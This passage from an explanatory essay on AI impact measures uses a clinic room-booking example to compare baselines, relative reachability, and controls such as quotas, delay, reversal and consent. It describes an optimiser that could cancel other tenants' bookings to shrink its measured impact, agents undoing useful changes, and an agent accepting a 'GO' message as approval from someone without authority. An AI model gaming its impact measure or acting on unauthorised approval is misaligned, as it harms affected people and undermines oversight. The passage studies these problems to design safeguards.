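| Baseline | Problem at the clinic |
|---|---|
| The building as it was when the optimiser started | The optimiser could reduce its measured impact by cancelling other tenants' new bookings |
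| The building as it would be if the optimiser had never acted | The optimiser has a reason to undo old changes, even if the clinic now relies on them |
| The building as it would be if the optimiser stopped acting now | Rooms that it took last week count as normal |
| An agreed share of the rooms for each party | Someone has to negotiate the shares and revise them |

Undoing earlier changes can defeat the purpose of a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of an agent that saves a vase from breaking on a conveyor belt, then has a reason to put it back because the vase would have broken without the agent. But Naiff and Goel point out that some undoing is desirable, such as closing a door after fetching the groceries.

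Doing nothing can also be harmful. A self-driving car that stops steering on a bend will crash, and an optimiser that stops halfway through swapping two meetings may leave both groups in the same room. The third baseline also needs a forecast long enough to include delayed effects, since any harm from a booking for next month won't occur until then.

Economists have debated a similar problem under the name "external effects," which are costs or benefits that an activity has for people who aren't party to it. Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxing activities that harm others, so that whoever causes the harm takes its cost into account. Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that such harm is reciprocal. The tenants' meetings and the patients keep each other out, and the causal diagram has a path in each direction.

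Suppose a room is worth £90 a session to the clinic and £60 to a tenant. If bargaining costs nothing, the clinic gets the room whoever has the first right to it, because it can pay a tenant who holds that right anything between £60 and £90. The right affects only whether the clinic has to pay. But if the assistant and the optimiser have no way to bargain, whichever party holds the right keeps the room. Coase's argument therefore favours the fourth baseline here, since the parties must settle the rights in advance. It doesn't show what shares would be fair, and the patients take no part in the negotiation.

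After choosing a baseline, the clinic still has to measure the difference from it. Relative reachability, one of the measures that Naiff and Goel review, averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world:

```
impact = average over states s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0 )
```

R is close to 1 if the agent can reach s quickly and 0 if it can't reach s. As Naiff and Goel note, R measures what the acting agent can still do. The optimiser can cancel its own bookings in one step, so by this measure booking every room has almost no impact. The clinic can't cancel those bookings, so it should calculate R for the assistant instead. It should also weight the states by importance, because losing the only isolation room matters more than losing one of five similar offices.

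### Quotas, delay, reversal and consent

A quota is the simplest way to enforce an agreed share. If the optimiser may hold at most four of the six rooms, the assistant always has two, and nobody has to establish why the optimiser tried to take more. The quota must specify which rooms are reserved, or the optimiser could leave the assistant the two least useful ones. Another drawback is that reserved rooms stand empty on quiet days.

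*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a quota on how far an AI system may shift a person's preferences, with a maximum for each step and a budget B for the whole period:

```
each shift ≤ δ_max        sum of all shifts ≤ B
```

The clinic could use the same method to limit the effect of the optimiser's forecasts on afternoon appointments. But preferences and habits are much harder to count than rooms. According to the proposal, the right baseline for preference change also depends on culture and a person's stage of development.

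Delay gives people time to object. If a booking takes effect only after a day, a nurse can challenge it before the assistant moves any patients. But delay helps little with a slow shift in the data, where no single booking looks unusual. It also makes the building less useful to tenants with urgent needs.

Being able to reverse a change helps only until someone acts on it. Cancelling a booking frees the room but doesn't undo the week a patient spent waiting. Learned behaviour is even harder to reverse, as the weeks of extra use after the sleep campaign suggest. If the assistant learns from appointments, the clinic should record which rooms were available each day so it can exclude distorted periods from later training.

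Requiring consent suits rare actions with serious effects, such as booking the last free room. The "GO" message shows that an agent may accept permission from someone with no right to give it. The booking system should therefore require a capability that only a nurse holds, and ignore any text that claims approval. To keep consent requests rare, the clinic should also set a quota of ordinary bookings that don't need consent.

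The clinic can also estimate what would have happened without the optimiser. It could have the building release rooms without using the forecast on one day in ten, chosen at random, and compare the assistant's appointments on those days with the rest. In the numerical example, afternoon use would be about 30% on days when the forecast wasn't used and 23% on other days. The comparison would understate the effect if patients were already used to coming in the morning.
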